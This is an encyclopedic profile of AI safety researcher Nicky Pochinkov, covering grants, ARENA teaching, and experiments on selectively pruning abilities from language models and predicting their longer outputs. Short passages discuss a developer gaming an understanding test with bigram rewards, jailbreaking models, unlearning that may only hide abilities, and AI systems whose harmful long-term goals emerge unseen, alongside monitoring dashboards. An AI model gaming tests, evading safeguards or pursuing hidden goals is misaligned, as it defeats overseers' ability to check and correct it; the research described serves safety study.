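# Nicky Pochinkov: research on separating abilities and predicting outputs in language models

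## Career, funding and early writing, 2022 to 2026

Nicky Pochinkov is an independent researcher in AI safety, a field where researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Pochinkov works on interpretability, the branch concerned with explaining a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it, and studies large language models, the systems that generate text in products such as ChatGPT. Pochinkov has mostly investigated whether a model's abilities, such as writing computer code, sit in separate parts that a researcher can remove, and whether a model's internal state shows much more of its upcoming text than the next word.

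The first question led to work with Nandi Schoots on deleting selected parts of a model. The second led to a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, and then to ParaScopes, a method for reconstructing a model's next paragraph before the model has written it. Pochinkov also co-wrote a 2026 paper on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. Pochinkov publishes papers under the first names Nicky and Nicholas, and posts as NickyP on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI safety researchers share early work.

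### MATS and the Long-Term Future Fund

By September 2022 Pochinkov was a scholar in MATS, then called SERI MATS. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, who helped run the programme, describe it as education and research mentorship for people entering AI safety. In 2022 scholars spent eight weeks in a shared office in Berkeley, each working with one of a handful of established researchers, including Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth. The programme was much smaller then than in its fifth round, which had 63 scholars and 20 mentors.

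Pochinkov then received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that paid for work on catastrophic risks, including risks from AI. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, a payout report by the fund's managers, list a six-month stipend of $50,000 for Pochinkov, decided in September 2022. It was meant to let a MATS scholar continue theoretical alignment research, "trying to better understand how ML models work", to reduce extinction-level risk from future AI. Secondary listings also credit Pochinkov with a twelve-month grant of $70,000 in January 2023. The payout report covers that month but has no such entry under their name. Some recipients asked the fund not to report their grants publicly, so the missing entry does not disprove the second grant, but it remains unconfirmed.

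The fund had given MATS itself $316,000 in June 2022, and it was paying several other people to study modularity, the degree to which a network is made of parts that do distinct jobs. Lucius Bushnaq, Callum McDougall and Avery Griffin received $125,000 in May 2022 to investigate how modularity arises in neural networks. David Hahnemann and Luan Ademi received $26,342 for work on modularity in the same month as Pochinkov's grant.

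Independent researchers work without an employer or university post and live on grants, which often last a few months. Caleb Parikh, one of the fund's managers, noted that MATS offered fewer natural routes into a managed job than an internship would, and that many of its scholars went on to grants for independent projects. Pochinkov also went from MATS to grant-funded independent work. These grants offered less security than a salary and no health insurance, office space or administrative support, but they gave researchers more freedom to choose what to work on. The fund expected grantees to work full time, and its managers often aimed to pay new and unproven applicants roughly 70% of what they could earn in industry.

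Bergal and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund approved 37.4% of all applications between January 2022 and April 2023, or half of those that passed a first screening. Money became scarcer, and the managers raised their bar at the end of 2022. They estimated that they would have rejected 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year under the new bar. The Transformative AI Fund has since replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

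### Mentoring and teaching

Pochinkov went from being a scholar to supervising other people's first projects. They led a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme where applicants join teams to work on projects proposed by research leads. The project was on modelling the trajectories of language models, meaning the longer course that a model's output takes. Pochinkov also wrote a guide to the camp's 2024 projects for readers who found the full list hard to get through, briefly describing each project and the skills its team wanted. They have also mentored at SPAR, a part-time remote programme that pairs aspiring researchers with more experienced ones for a project lasting a few months.

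Pochinkov has taught most regularly at ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, where they have been a teaching assistant in four consecutive rounds. ARENA describes itself as a four-to-five-week bootcamp in machine learning engineering with a focus on AI safety. It takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for people in the field.

| Round | Dates | Participants | Pochinkov's role |
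|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | 28 April to 30 May 2025 | 28 | One of four rotating teaching assistants |
| ARENA 6.0 | 1 September to 3 October 2025 | 27 | Assistant in every week; compute infrastructure |
| ARENA 7.0 | 5 January to 6 February 2026 | 29 | Assistant in every week; compute infrastructure |
| ARENA 8.0 | 25 May to 26 June 2026 | 26 | Assistant in every week; compute infrastructure |

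Compute infrastructure means the machines on which participants train and run models. Participants need them every day because the course is built around programming exercises. The course starts with an optional week on the basics of neural networks. It then spends a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it) and evaluating language models, and participants work on their own projects in the last week. In the interpretability week, which is closest to Pochinkov's research, participants learn how to train a language model and sample text from it. They also work with probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from another model's internal numbers.

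Participants in all four rounds rated themselves much more competent in interpretability at the end than at the start. The average rating rose from 3.7 to 7.0 out of 10 in the seventh round, and from 3.7 to 6.4 in the eighth. These are self-assessments by whole cohorts, so they can't be used to measure one assistant's contribution. ARENA expanded its curriculum considerably before the eighth round. It names only David Quarel, James Hindmarch and McDougall, who founded the programme, as writers of the new material, and it thanks Pochinkov for the teaching and the machines. The eighth round drew 571 applications, the most so far, and ARENA scheduled a ninth for October and November 2026.

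### Early speculative writing

In *Speculation on Path-Dependance [sic] in Large Language Models*, an early LessWrong post, Pochinkov speculates about path dependence, the extent to which a finished model depends on accidents of its training, such as its random starting numbers or the order of its training examples. When path dependence is low, two training runs on the same data produce much the same model, so what a researcher learns about one should hold for the other, but when it is high, two models can score alike on every test and still behave differently in a new situation. Path dependence also matters for research on modularity, because a map of where one model keeps its abilities may be useless for a second model trained in the same way.

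*What Makes an Idea Understandable?* distinguishes ideas that are natural to an architecture from ideas that are natural to a culture. Architecturally natural ideas suit the way a mind is built. People recognise faces without lessons, for example, but struggle to picture a five-dimensional shape. Culturally natural ideas suit what a mind has learned from its surroundings, as "checkmate" does for chess players. A language model is built very differently from a brain but has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it could plausibly share many of our cultural ideas and few of our built-in ones. How far its ideas overlap with ours matters for interpretability, because researchers can only recognise a concept inside a model if they have some version of it themselves.

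Pochinkov commented on someone else's proposal that developers show they understand a model by predicting its outputs, without having to be right every time. Pochinkov pointed out that a developer could cheat by slightly rewarding the model during training for following bigram statistics, which are counts of how often one word follows another. The developer could then use a table of those counts to predict the model's most likely outputs just well enough to pass the test. The model would be a little worse, and the developer would still understand only the table. Pochinkov thought a developer could also cheat this way with a small, easily understood model trained separately.

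### Token vectors as directions

Pochinkov's tutorial *LLM Basics: Embedding Spaces* covers a more basic topic, the spaces in which language models represent text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In OPT-125M, a small open model from Meta that Pochinkov used in early experiments, each vector has 768 entries.

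The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to each token's vector and adds it to that vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. An attention layer moves information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can include the information that "river" came earlier. A feed-forward layer, also called an MLP layer, processes each token's vector on its own. A single unit in either type of layer is a neuron, and the number it outputs for a given input is its activation. In the final step, the unembedding, the model compares the last vector in the stream with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

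It is tempting to picture all these vectors as points in space, with related tokens close together. The tutorial's subtitle is "Transformer Token Vectors Are Not Points in Space", and Pochinkov's alternative is to think of each vector as a direction with a size. The reason lies in the arithmetic. Write *h* for the final vector in the stream and *w* for the stored vector of some token. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance between them is

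√[(h₁ − w₁)² + (h₂ − w₂)² + …]

but the model never computes this. The logit is, apart from details that vary between models, the dot product

h · w = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … = |h| |w| cos θ

where |h| and |w| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. Dividing by both lengths leaves cos θ alone, which is known as cosine similarity.

A two-dimensional example shows that the token nearest to *h* doesn't always get the highest score. Let *h* be (1, 1). A token stored at (1, 1) is at distance zero and scores 2, while a token stored at (3, 3) is about 2.8 away and scores 6. Both point in the same direction as *h*, but the model ranks the second higher because its vector is longer.

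A reader objected that distance was still relevant. Pochinkov called the point important and said they would probably edit the post, but maintained that direction matters more than distance even in the unembedding, because the formula for the logits is much closer to cosine similarity than to Euclidean distance. They also agreed that the vectors can be pictured as points on a high-dimensional sphere, but said that writing the points down that way is awkward in practice.

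The objection has some force. The squared distance between *h* and *w* equals |h|² + |w|² − 2(h · w), so if every stored vector had the same length, the nearest token would always have the highest score, and the two pictures would agree. The more the lengths vary, the more the two pictures can differ. In Pochinkov's favour, most transformers rescale the stream to a roughly standard size before each layer processes it, which removes much of the information in its length and leaves the direction.

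### A first search for separate parts

In an early attempt to find modularity, described in the post *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, Pochinkov used cosine similarity to compare the vectors a model's layers produced for texts on different topics. If similar topics consistently gave similar vectors and different topics gave different ones, that would hint that the model had specialised parts.

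In the comments, Pochinkov acknowledged that cosine similarity ignores length, so two vectors that are both almost zero can look completely different when they should count as nearly the same. Pochinkov had tried a "scaled" version, which divides every vector by the length of the longest one to preserve their relative sizes. This gave slightly better graphs, but every vector now looked most similar to the longest one, and patterns among the small vectors became hard to see. It did not solve the problem of near-zero vectors either. Pochinkov concluded that cosine similarity had been somewhat useful for showing trends but would probably not support deeper analysis.

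A reader suggested looking for parts of the network that activate for some topics but not others, like regions in a brain scan. Pochinkov replied that they had had the same analogy in mind, but that their method had not tracked it as well as they would have liked. They had already looked at attention heads, the smaller units that work in parallel within an attention layer. In OPT-125M, each head outputs 64 numbers, and the heads were not clearly better than whole layers at distinguishing categories of text. Most of the difference came from one unusually large number, and no head seemed to respond to a particular category. Pochinkov had tested only one small model, and still thought there might be something interesting in how the heads select which tokens to draw on.

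The residual stream was a harder problem. Every layer adds to the same running vector, and Pochinkov admitted that they still struggled to see how modularity could apply to it. They planned to look next at the activations themselves instead of the output each layer adds to the stream. They also pointed to research on MoEfication and contextual sparsity, in which others had shown that a model often needs only a fraction of its units for a given input. Those researchers mostly wanted to make models more efficient, but Pochinkov thought their methods could be adapted to find which units belong to which ability.

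## Removing one ability while keeping others, 2022 to 2024

Pochinkov credits Lucius Bushnaq's work on modularity with inspiring their own. People who study modularity for AI safety hope that modular networks will be easier to understand, because researchers could study one part at a time. Pochinkov had the more ambitious hope that developers could replace a model's goal with a better one, if a separable part of the model held that goal. Pochinkov had no evidence that current models contain such a part, so they started with abilities and mostly used writing code as their test case.

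Pochinkov wrote *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, the post about their first search, at MATS under John Wentworth. In it, they described success as removing everything from a model except the parts responsible for code, and then seeing the model continue a passage of Shakespeare with code. Pochinkov noted that someone could fake this result by tampering with the unembedding while the rest of the model still processed Shakespeare.

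Existing definitions of modularity didn't fit transformers well. One looks for clusters of strongly connected units in a network's graph, but an attention layer has no obvious fixed graph because its connections depend on the number of input tokens. Pochinkov also looked for a "tight pass", a point where a network compresses its information into few numbers, as it might if one module were passing a summary to another. The residual stream carries the input past every layer, so they couldn't test the whole model at once. In single layers, they found a tight pass in the feed-forward part but no clear one in the attention part. A test on full-length inputs would have needed about 1.4 terabytes of data. They also compared vectors for different texts, including in the larger OPT-2.7B, and found no strong evidence for or against modules.

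### A percentage for separability

In March 2023 Pochinkov posted a report on LessWrong describing a more direct test, which was to delete neurons and see which abilities disappeared. They wanted to measure separability, the extent to which different parts of a system are separately and uniquely responsible for different tasks. They tested several sizes of OPT and Galactica, two model families from Meta. They used three datasets to represent abilities: the Pile, a large collection of general text; Code, a set of programs in many languages; and Python, the part of Code written in that language. They measured ability by how often a model predicted the next token correctly.

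They compared each neuron's activations on two datasets, deleted the neurons that seemed to matter most for the unwanted ability, measured accuracy on both datasets and repeated the process. Plotting one accuracy against the other after each round gives what Pochinkov calls a pruning trajectory. Random deletion reduces both accuracies about equally, so the curve runs roughly diagonally down to zero. If some neurons were used only for coding, deleting them would first lower accuracy on code but not on general text, and the curve would drop almost vertically before turning towards zero.

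The area under the curve turns this shape into a number. On Pochinkov's scale a straight diagonal has an area of 1, and perfect separation has an area of 0 or 2, depending on which ability the researcher removes. The separability percentage is

100 × |1 − area|

so areas of 0.3 and 1.7 both give 70%.

Code and general text were about 65–75% separable in the larger models and 45–65% in the smaller ones. Python and code in general were only 25–35% separable in models with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and less than 10% separable in models with 125 million, where targeted deletion did hardly better than random deletion. This is unsurprising, since a neuron that helps with brackets or loops is useful in many programming languages.

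Pochinkov called the metric flawed. The Pile itself contains code, which probably made coding look less separable than it was. The area also counts every stage of pruning, including those where the model is already badly damaged. A developer would accept only a small loss in the abilities to be kept, and over that range the method might do worse than the area suggests. The percentage depends on the pruning technique too, so a low score could mean either that two abilities are entangled or that the technique picked the wrong neurons. Pochinkov thought a better metric would compare each result with random pruning. They also admitted changing datasets without updating the list of common tokens that one of their accuracy measures skipped.

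Feed-forward neurons separated code from text better than attention neurons did. Pochinkov suggested that attention layers do mostly general work and feed-forward layers do task-specific work, but warned that this hypothesis was "particularly likely to be incorrect". Zhang, Zeng and colleagues had already found, in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023), that neurons mainly specialise in one function, and that a modular structure settles early in training, before the individual neurons do. Pochinkov acknowledged the overlap and considered the study of attention neurons their own report's main contribution.

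### Selective pruning

Pochinkov then worked with Nandi Schoots, a researcher at King's College London, to turn the test into a method of machine unlearning, which removes knowledge or an ability from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. They presented it as *Dissecting Large Language Models* at a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine learning conference. The full account is in Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), *Dissecting Language Models*, which the Long-Term Future Fund partly funded.

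Selective pruning deletes the neurons that matter much more for an unwanted ability than for the abilities to be kept. It needs a forget dataset, with examples of the unwanted ability, and a retain dataset, with examples of everything else. Most neurons output roughly zero most of the time, so Pochinkov and Schoots assumed that a neuron conveys information when its activation moves away from zero. They tried four measures of a neuron's importance to a dataset *D*, where *z* is the neuron's activation on each item:

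- I_freq(D, n) = the share of items on which z > 0
- I_abs(D, n) = the average of |z|
- I_rms(D, n) = the square root of the average of z²
- I_std(D, n) = the standard deviation of z

The average absolute activation, I_abs, worked most reliably. A neuron's score is the ratio of its importance to the two datasets:

Score(n) = I(D_forget, n) / (I(D_retain, n) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the neurons with the highest scores go first.

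In an invented example, a model has two neurons. Neuron A has activations of 0, 1.2 and 1.5 on three tokens of code, and 0, 0 and 0.3 on three tokens of ordinary text. Its averages are 0.9 and 0.1, so its score is about 9. Neuron B has activations of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 on the code and 1.3, 1.5 and 1.7 on the text. Its averages are 1.2 and 1.5, so its score is 0.8. Neuron B is more active on code than A, but the method deletes A first because A is hardly active on ordinary text.

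In the main experiments, Pochinkov and Schoots collected activations over 100,000 next-token predictions, scored all the feed-forward neurons and deleted the highest-scoring 2% by setting their weights to zero. They measured the damage, recalculated the scores on the pruned model and deleted another 2%, repeating this until no feed-forward neurons remained after 50 steps. A developer would stop much earlier, for example when accuracy on the retain dataset had fallen by a set amount.

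They recalculated the scores because other parts of a model can take over a task when its usual neurons are gone. Recalculating had a modest benefit. In OPT-1.3B, deleting the same number of neurons all at once did slightly better early on, though the difference was barely larger than the statistical error. Later, deleting them all at once gave odd results, with accuracy on code sometimes rising as more neurons were deleted.

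### How selective the pruning was

In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model Pochinkov and Schoots tested, removing about 80% of the accuracy on code also removed 20% of the accuracy on the Pile. When they stopped at a 5% loss on the Pile, they had removed only about 35% of the accuracy on code. Coding is a broad ability, but a developer who wanted to keep the model nearly intact would have left much of its coding ability in place. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. By the time perplexity on code had risen 64-fold, perplexity on the Pile had doubled.

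They repeated the comparison between feed-forward and attention neurons on four models. The table gives the largest difference, over 50 steps, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on the Pile. A higher number means more selective pruning.

| Neurons deleted | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

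Pruning feed-forward neurons worked much better than attention pruning in every model except Pythia, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. Pochinkov and Schoots write that feed-forward pruning was marginally more effective in Pythia too, although these figures put attention pruning slightly ahead. On a looser measure of accuracy, after 20 larger steps, feed-forward pruning led slightly, by 38.7 to 37.4. Deleting whole attention heads worked much worse, scoring between 15.1 and 18.9 on the looser measure.

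Pythia was also the only model in the table whose developers hadn't used dropout, a technique that randomly switches off some units during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread each ability over more neurons and make it harder to remove. After seeing the results, they suggested that dropout makes neurons more specialised, and that using it on attention neurons might make those easier to separate too. The evidence for this is weak because Pythia differs from the other models in more than dropout. A proper test would train two otherwise identical models, one with dropout and one without.

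They also used selective pruning to reduce toxic writing. In GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, they deleted 6.5% of the attention neurons, and the share of toxic comments among 1,000 generated samples fell from 3.5% to 0.3%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 18.0 to 18.5. An earlier method, which fine-tunes a model on toxic comments and then subtracts the change from its weights, cut the toxic share from 4.8% to 0.8% for the same rise in perplexity. The starting points differ, so the comparison is approximate, but pruning did roughly as well or better.

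In Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, one small round of pruning reduced toxic comments from 1.5% to zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. After two rounds, the model's MMLU score was zero and its text was garbled. Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that they had deleted a few critical feed-forward neurons with very large activations. The ratio in the pruning score doesn't protect such a neuron if it is more active on toxic text.

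A test on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, compared selective pruning with several other unlearning methods at making a model forget one class. Pruning reduced accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero, and on the other classes from 89.8% to 89.4%. When the target was mushrooms, pruning left 3.0% accuracy on that class and 89.5% on the others. Among the methods that avoid full retraining, selective pruning preserved the other classes best, but some other methods removed mushrooms completely. One of these, selective synaptic dampening, weakens the relevant weights and kept 88.6% accuracy on the other classes.

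### Whether pruning removes or hides an ability

A model trained to refuse a request may still have the underlying knowledge, and users can sometimes get around the refusal. Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesised that methods like theirs are more likely to remove an unwanted behaviour than to hide it. This is plausible because these methods delete neurons, but a drop in accuracy can't prove it, since a model might lose one essential step in a process and keep the rest.

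Pochinkov and Schoots did not run the obvious test, which is to retrain the pruned model briefly on the forget dataset and measure how fast the ability comes back. Retraining large models is expensive, so they listed it as future work. They also left open whether they had removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text that looks like a program.

They had discussed such tests in *Machine Unlearning Evaluations as Interpretability Benchmarks*, an October 2023 forum post that proposes using unlearning to check interpretability research. If a researcher has correctly found the part of a model responsible for an ability, removing that part should destroy the ability and spare the others. One possible measure is relearning time, and the post suggests that low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, could make this test practical after small changes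 to a model. A stricter measure compares the relearning time with that of a model that never saw the forgotten data. Pochinkov considered this too expensive for large language models because it requires training a second model. One reader objected that standard unlearning tests remove random samples or a whole class, and that methods can pass them but still fail on data chosen by an adversary.

Later researchers often found that a little further training brought back abilities that unlearning had seemed to remove. But Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some of these relearning tests add substantial new information to the model, so an ability that returns may be newly learned. A fair test of selective pruning would therefore need the stricter comparison that Pochinkov thought would take too many resources.

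### Choosing a value for a deleted neuron

Selective pruning sets a deleted neuron's activation to zero, on the assumption that zero is its usual value. A minority of attention neurons usually have a nonzero value, and some have two common values, neither of them zero. Setting such a neuron to zero removes its information and also gives the next layers a value they rarely receive, which may cause further damage.

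Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, tested this idea and proposed "peak ablation" as a remedy. They sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and set the neuron to the midpoint of the bin with the most activations. They compared this with setting the neuron to zero, setting it to its average activation, and replacing its activation with one from a random input. In each test they chose attention neurons at random and ablated them in steps of 10%.

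In the two models that generate text, OPT-1.3B and Mistral 7B, fixing neurons at their peaks did slightly less damage than setting them to their averages or to zero. Mistral predicted 60.1% of tokens correctly when intact. With half of its attention neurons ablated, it predicted 51.3% correctly using peaks, 49.7% using averages, 48.0% using zeros, and between 18% and 27% using random replacement. In an image model, the choice between peak, average and zero made no significant difference. In RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, peak ablation was slightly better at first but worse than zero once 90% of the neurons were ablated. Setting neurons to zero was therefore a reasonable choice for selective pruning, though it probably made some neurons look a little more important than they were.

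In August 2024, Pochinkov and other collaborators reported that patterns of which neurons matter for which task existed to some extent even in untrained models with random weights. A neuron's high score for one task is therefore not enough to show that it learned to specialise in that task.

### Neurons as units, and training for separability

All of this work assumes that a neuron is a sensible thing to delete. Pochinkov had doubted this for attention layers, where nothing obvious forces information to line up with single neurons. In the March 2023 report, they used singular value decomposition, a way of factoring a matrix into perpendicular directions, to replace the neurons in each attention head with mixtures of them while leaving the model's output almost unchanged. They expected the mixtures to separate abilities better than the neurons had, but the mixtures did no better and possibly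 slightly worse. This result moved Pochinkov towards the view that models compute along individual neurons, though they also suggested that noise may have led the decomposition to the wrong mixtures.

Anthropic's researchers were then moving the other way, claiming that "there are better units of analysis than individual neurons" (quoted in Willison, October 2023), namely features, which are patterns across many neurons. Opinion has since shifted back somewhat. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable on their own, and estimated that about 90% of those in one open language model have a single main job. The following month, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at the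 same time. Both fit Pochinkov's guess much better than the 2023 consensus did, although a failed decomposition was weak evidence for the guess. Cammarata's estimate treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, whereas I_abs combines them, so selective pruning could delete a useful job along with an unwanted one.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models*, call the question of how models divide their functions among neurons highly unexplored. They propose a method for sorting neurons from different layers into modules without specifying the functions in advance.

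Pochinkov's March 2023 report also suggested training models to be more separable from the start. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) do this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* with a method called GRAM, developed at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. They add a small group of extra neurons to every feed-forward layer for each sensitive subject, such as virology. When the model trains on virology, they update the virology neurons more often than the general ones, which they sometimes freeze entirely. Deleting the virology neurons afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology.

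Roland and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could recover the removed knowledge, a test missing from the selective pruning paper. Among models with 800 million parameters, the GRAM model resisted recovery about as well as models that had never trained on the sensitive data, while a model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method for finished models, regained the knowledge almost completely. MaxEnt is a different method from selective pruning, so this result doesn't show how a pruned model would fare. GRAM requires developers to choose the sensitive subjects before training and label at least some of the data, whereas selective pruning works on an existing model.

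## The AI Safety Camp project on predicting longer outputs, 2023 to 2025

Pochinkov had measured separability by next-token accuracy, which shows little about how a model's writing changes after a researcher alters it. The researcher has to generate and read many samples to see those changes. Pochinkov wanted a quicker way to describe what a model is likely to write over several paragraphs, and in 2023 this goal grew into a separate research agenda and then a team project at AI Safety Camp.

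### Goals that appear only over many steps

Pochinkov first set out the idea in a LessWrong post, *Ideation and Trajectory Modelling in Language Models*, published between the March 2023 report on separability and the October 2023 post on unlearning. They labelled the post exploratory and warned that they might be confused about parts of it.

The main example is a robot that walks one mile north every day if it can. The goal of reaching the North Pole appears nowhere in its program, though someone who watched the robot for long enough could work out where it was going. Pochinkov worried that an AI system might similarly have harmless-looking short-term goals and no explicit long-term goal, yet still cause harm. Developers would probably notice a model with plainly bad short-term goals, such as giving malicious advice, and retrain it. If a model explicitly encoded a bad long-term goal, researchers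 could try to find it inside the model. Neither check would catch a goal that only emerges from many repeated steps.

In psychology, "ideation" means forming ideas. People who start a task consider only a small range of approaches, and Pochinkov suspected that a model's activations after it reads a prompt might narrow its output in a similar way. A prompt that begins with the ingredients for a sponge cake will almost certainly lead to a recipe, while the single word "Introduction" could be followed by text on almost any subject. The model's uncertainty about the next token is a poor measure of how narrow the range is, because a model can assign a high probability to a line break even when many different texts could follow it.

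Pochinkov wanted a predictor that would take the prompt and the model's activations and return the smallest set of continuations that covers the plausible ones. It should predict the model's own output better than it predicts how a human author continued the text. Otherwise it may have learned only about writing in general. One test proposed in the post is to fine-tune a model so that, when asked what PDFs are, it describes an invented sport called "Precise and Dynamic Footwork" 10% of the time. A predictor that uses the activations should detect the new possibility.

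The robot example raises a difficulty for this plan. If a system doesn't encode its long-term goal, a probe can't read that goal from its activations. The predictor would instead have to learn from examples how each stage of a trajectory leads to the next.

### Chains of themes

Pochinkov's approach was to predict a chain of "themes", which are short labels for sections of text. They described the method in *Modelling Trajectories of Language Models*, a research agenda that LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* page dates to 13 November 2023.

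In the agenda's example, the prompt is a recipe title with a few ingredients. The predictor gives a 99% chance that the next section will be recipe ingredients. Assuming that it is, the section after that has a 75% chance of being instructions, 15% of being a story and 8% of being a rating or review. If *a* stands for the activations and t₁ and t₂ for the first two themes, the probability of a chain is

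P(t₁, t₂ | a) = P(t₁ | a) × P(t₂ | t₁, a)

so ingredients followed by instructions has a probability of 0.99 × 0.75, or about 74%.

The agenda has four steps:

1. Generate several continuations for each of many prompts, and have a language model summarise each continuation as a chain of themes. Pochinkov allowed between two and eight weeks for this, or longer. They suggested starting with ten continuations of one prompt and then summarising ten more, to see whether the labels stayed accurate and consistent.
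2. Save the final layer's output at the last token of each prompt, and fit a linear regression from it to the likely themes.
3. Train a more complex predictor for longer chains. Pochinkov's first choice was a small transformer with two layers that takes in several activation vectors and outputs several themes.
4. If all of this goes smoothly, extend the method to other systems, such as agents trained by reinforcement learning.

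Pochinkov hoped the result would become a dashboard for overseeing models that would show what a model might do in advance and warn when it started to do something unexpected. They also wanted to use it to check interpretability research. After removing one ability from a model, a researcher could quickly see whether the model's other kinds of output had changed. The dashboard could also help evaluate activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Researchers were judging this method by generating many outputs and listing them. Pochinkov doubted that a first version would do much to reduce the risk of human extinction, but thought it was worth building on.

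Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues have since pursued a similar kind of monitoring in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They run a probe at every token of the reasoning and track how the probability of a concept changes, to test whether this predicts the model's later behaviour.

The obvious alternative to Pochinkov's method is to sample some outputs, which they considered slow and expensive. But their predictor also needs samples for its training data, so it saves work only if it handles prompts unlike the ones it was trained on. Pochinkov listed failure on such prompts as one of the main risks. Another was that a short chain of themes might leave out too much to be useful. They also thought the first step could easily take up the entire project, in which case the team would keep improving the summaries or turn to theory.

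The agenda also covers misuse. Someone could search for prompts that push a model onto unusual paths, either to learn how to block them or to "jailbreak" the model (get around its safety training). Pochinkov judged the risks relatively low compared with other research they had seen, but recommended testing for them before publishing results.

### The team at the 2024 camp

Applications closed on 1 December 2023. Pochinkov's ideal team had two experimentalists to write code, a theorist to work out what makes a good summary of a trajectory, and a "distiller" to turn messy ideas and results into readable text. Applicants needed a basic understanding of neural networks, and Pochinkov offered to teach them the important parts of how language models work. Pochinkov expected to spend 15 to 25 hours a week on the project and to hold online office hours at least three times a week.

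Four days before the deadline, Pochinkov posted their guide to the camp's projects. It covers more than twenty, from legal action over copyrighted training data to studying small transformers that solve mazes. In *AISC 2024*, Pochinkov warned that most project leads had not yet reviewed the summaries and that the lists of skills might be inaccurate.

The camp ran from mid-January to mid-April 2024. Research leads interviewed applicants and chose their own teams. The camp had 159 participants, more than any earlier camp, and only two staff, according to *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. AI Safety Camp later listed Pochinkov's proposal as one of four example proposals for people who wanted to lead a project.

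Éloïse Benito-Rodriguez, Einar Urdshals and Jasmina Nasufi worked on the project with Pochinkov. The team described five experiments in *Modelling Trajectories Interim Results*, a post that stayed in drafts for about a year, and gave a fuller account of the first experiment in a November 2025 paper, *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*. The experiments deal with how to represent a passage of text and whether anything about the next passage can be predicted. These questions are simpler than predicting a chain of themes, which none of the five experiments does.

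### Reading genre from activations

In the first experiment, the team tested whether a probe could identify a passage's genre from the activations of Mistral 7B Instruct, a version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions. They split texts into chunks, averaged the activations over all the tokens in each chunk, and trained probes to predict the chunk's genre from this average. The probes were simple classifiers from the Python library scikit-learn.

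The team used two datasets. For the first, which was synthetic, they wrote 68 prompts meant to produce different kinds of text, such as a fable for children or an explanation of a sorting algorithm. They had Mistral suggest similar prompts, threw out the bad ones, and generated texts of up to 500 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo Preview, an OpenAI model, then divided the texts into sections and labelled them. People reviewed the labels and removed mislabelled sections. This left 1,159 instructional sections, 699 explanatory, 548 speech, 542 narrative and 290 code. The second dataset was the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), a collection of web texts sorted by type, which the team simplified to fewer categories with one label per text.

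They scored the probes by F1, which combines two measures. For the label "speech", precision *P* is the share of sections labelled as speech that really are speech, and recall *R* is the share of real speech sections that the probe finds. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best scores were 98% on CORE and 71% on the synthetic texts. A probe that labelled every synthetic section "instructional" would be right 36% of the time, so 71% is much better than guessing. The 98% applies only to the simplified categories, which are probably easier to tell apart than the original ones.

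As a control, the team trained probes on a copy of Mistral with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. These probes did worse than the ones trained on the real model but still beat chance. The team describes the difference inconsistently in its post, first calling the control probes "much worse" and then calling the gap "surprisingly small".

An untrained model can still give away the genre of a text because its activations depend on which tokens the text contains. Suppose that *e*ᵥ is the model's vector for token *v*, and *f*ᵥ is the share of a chunk's tokens that are *v*. Before the first layer, the chunk's average vector is

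ā = Σ fᵥ eᵥ

A linear probe multiplies this by its own weights *w*, which gives

w · ā = Σ fᵥ (w · eᵥ)

The probe therefore adds up a score for each token, weighted by how often the token appears. Even if every *e*ᵥ is random, the probe can learn to associate curly brackets with code and quotation marks with speech. The residual stream carries much of this information through the later layers.

For this reason, the team suspected that their probes relied more on "spurious correlations" than on meaningful features of the text. Pochinkov had found a similar problem in the August 2024 study, where untrained models also showed some of the patterns that looked like specialisation. But the trained model may still represent genre despite the small gap, because if counting words is nearly enough to solve the task, there is little room to do better. Comparing texts that share a vocabulary but differ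 in genre would be a better test.

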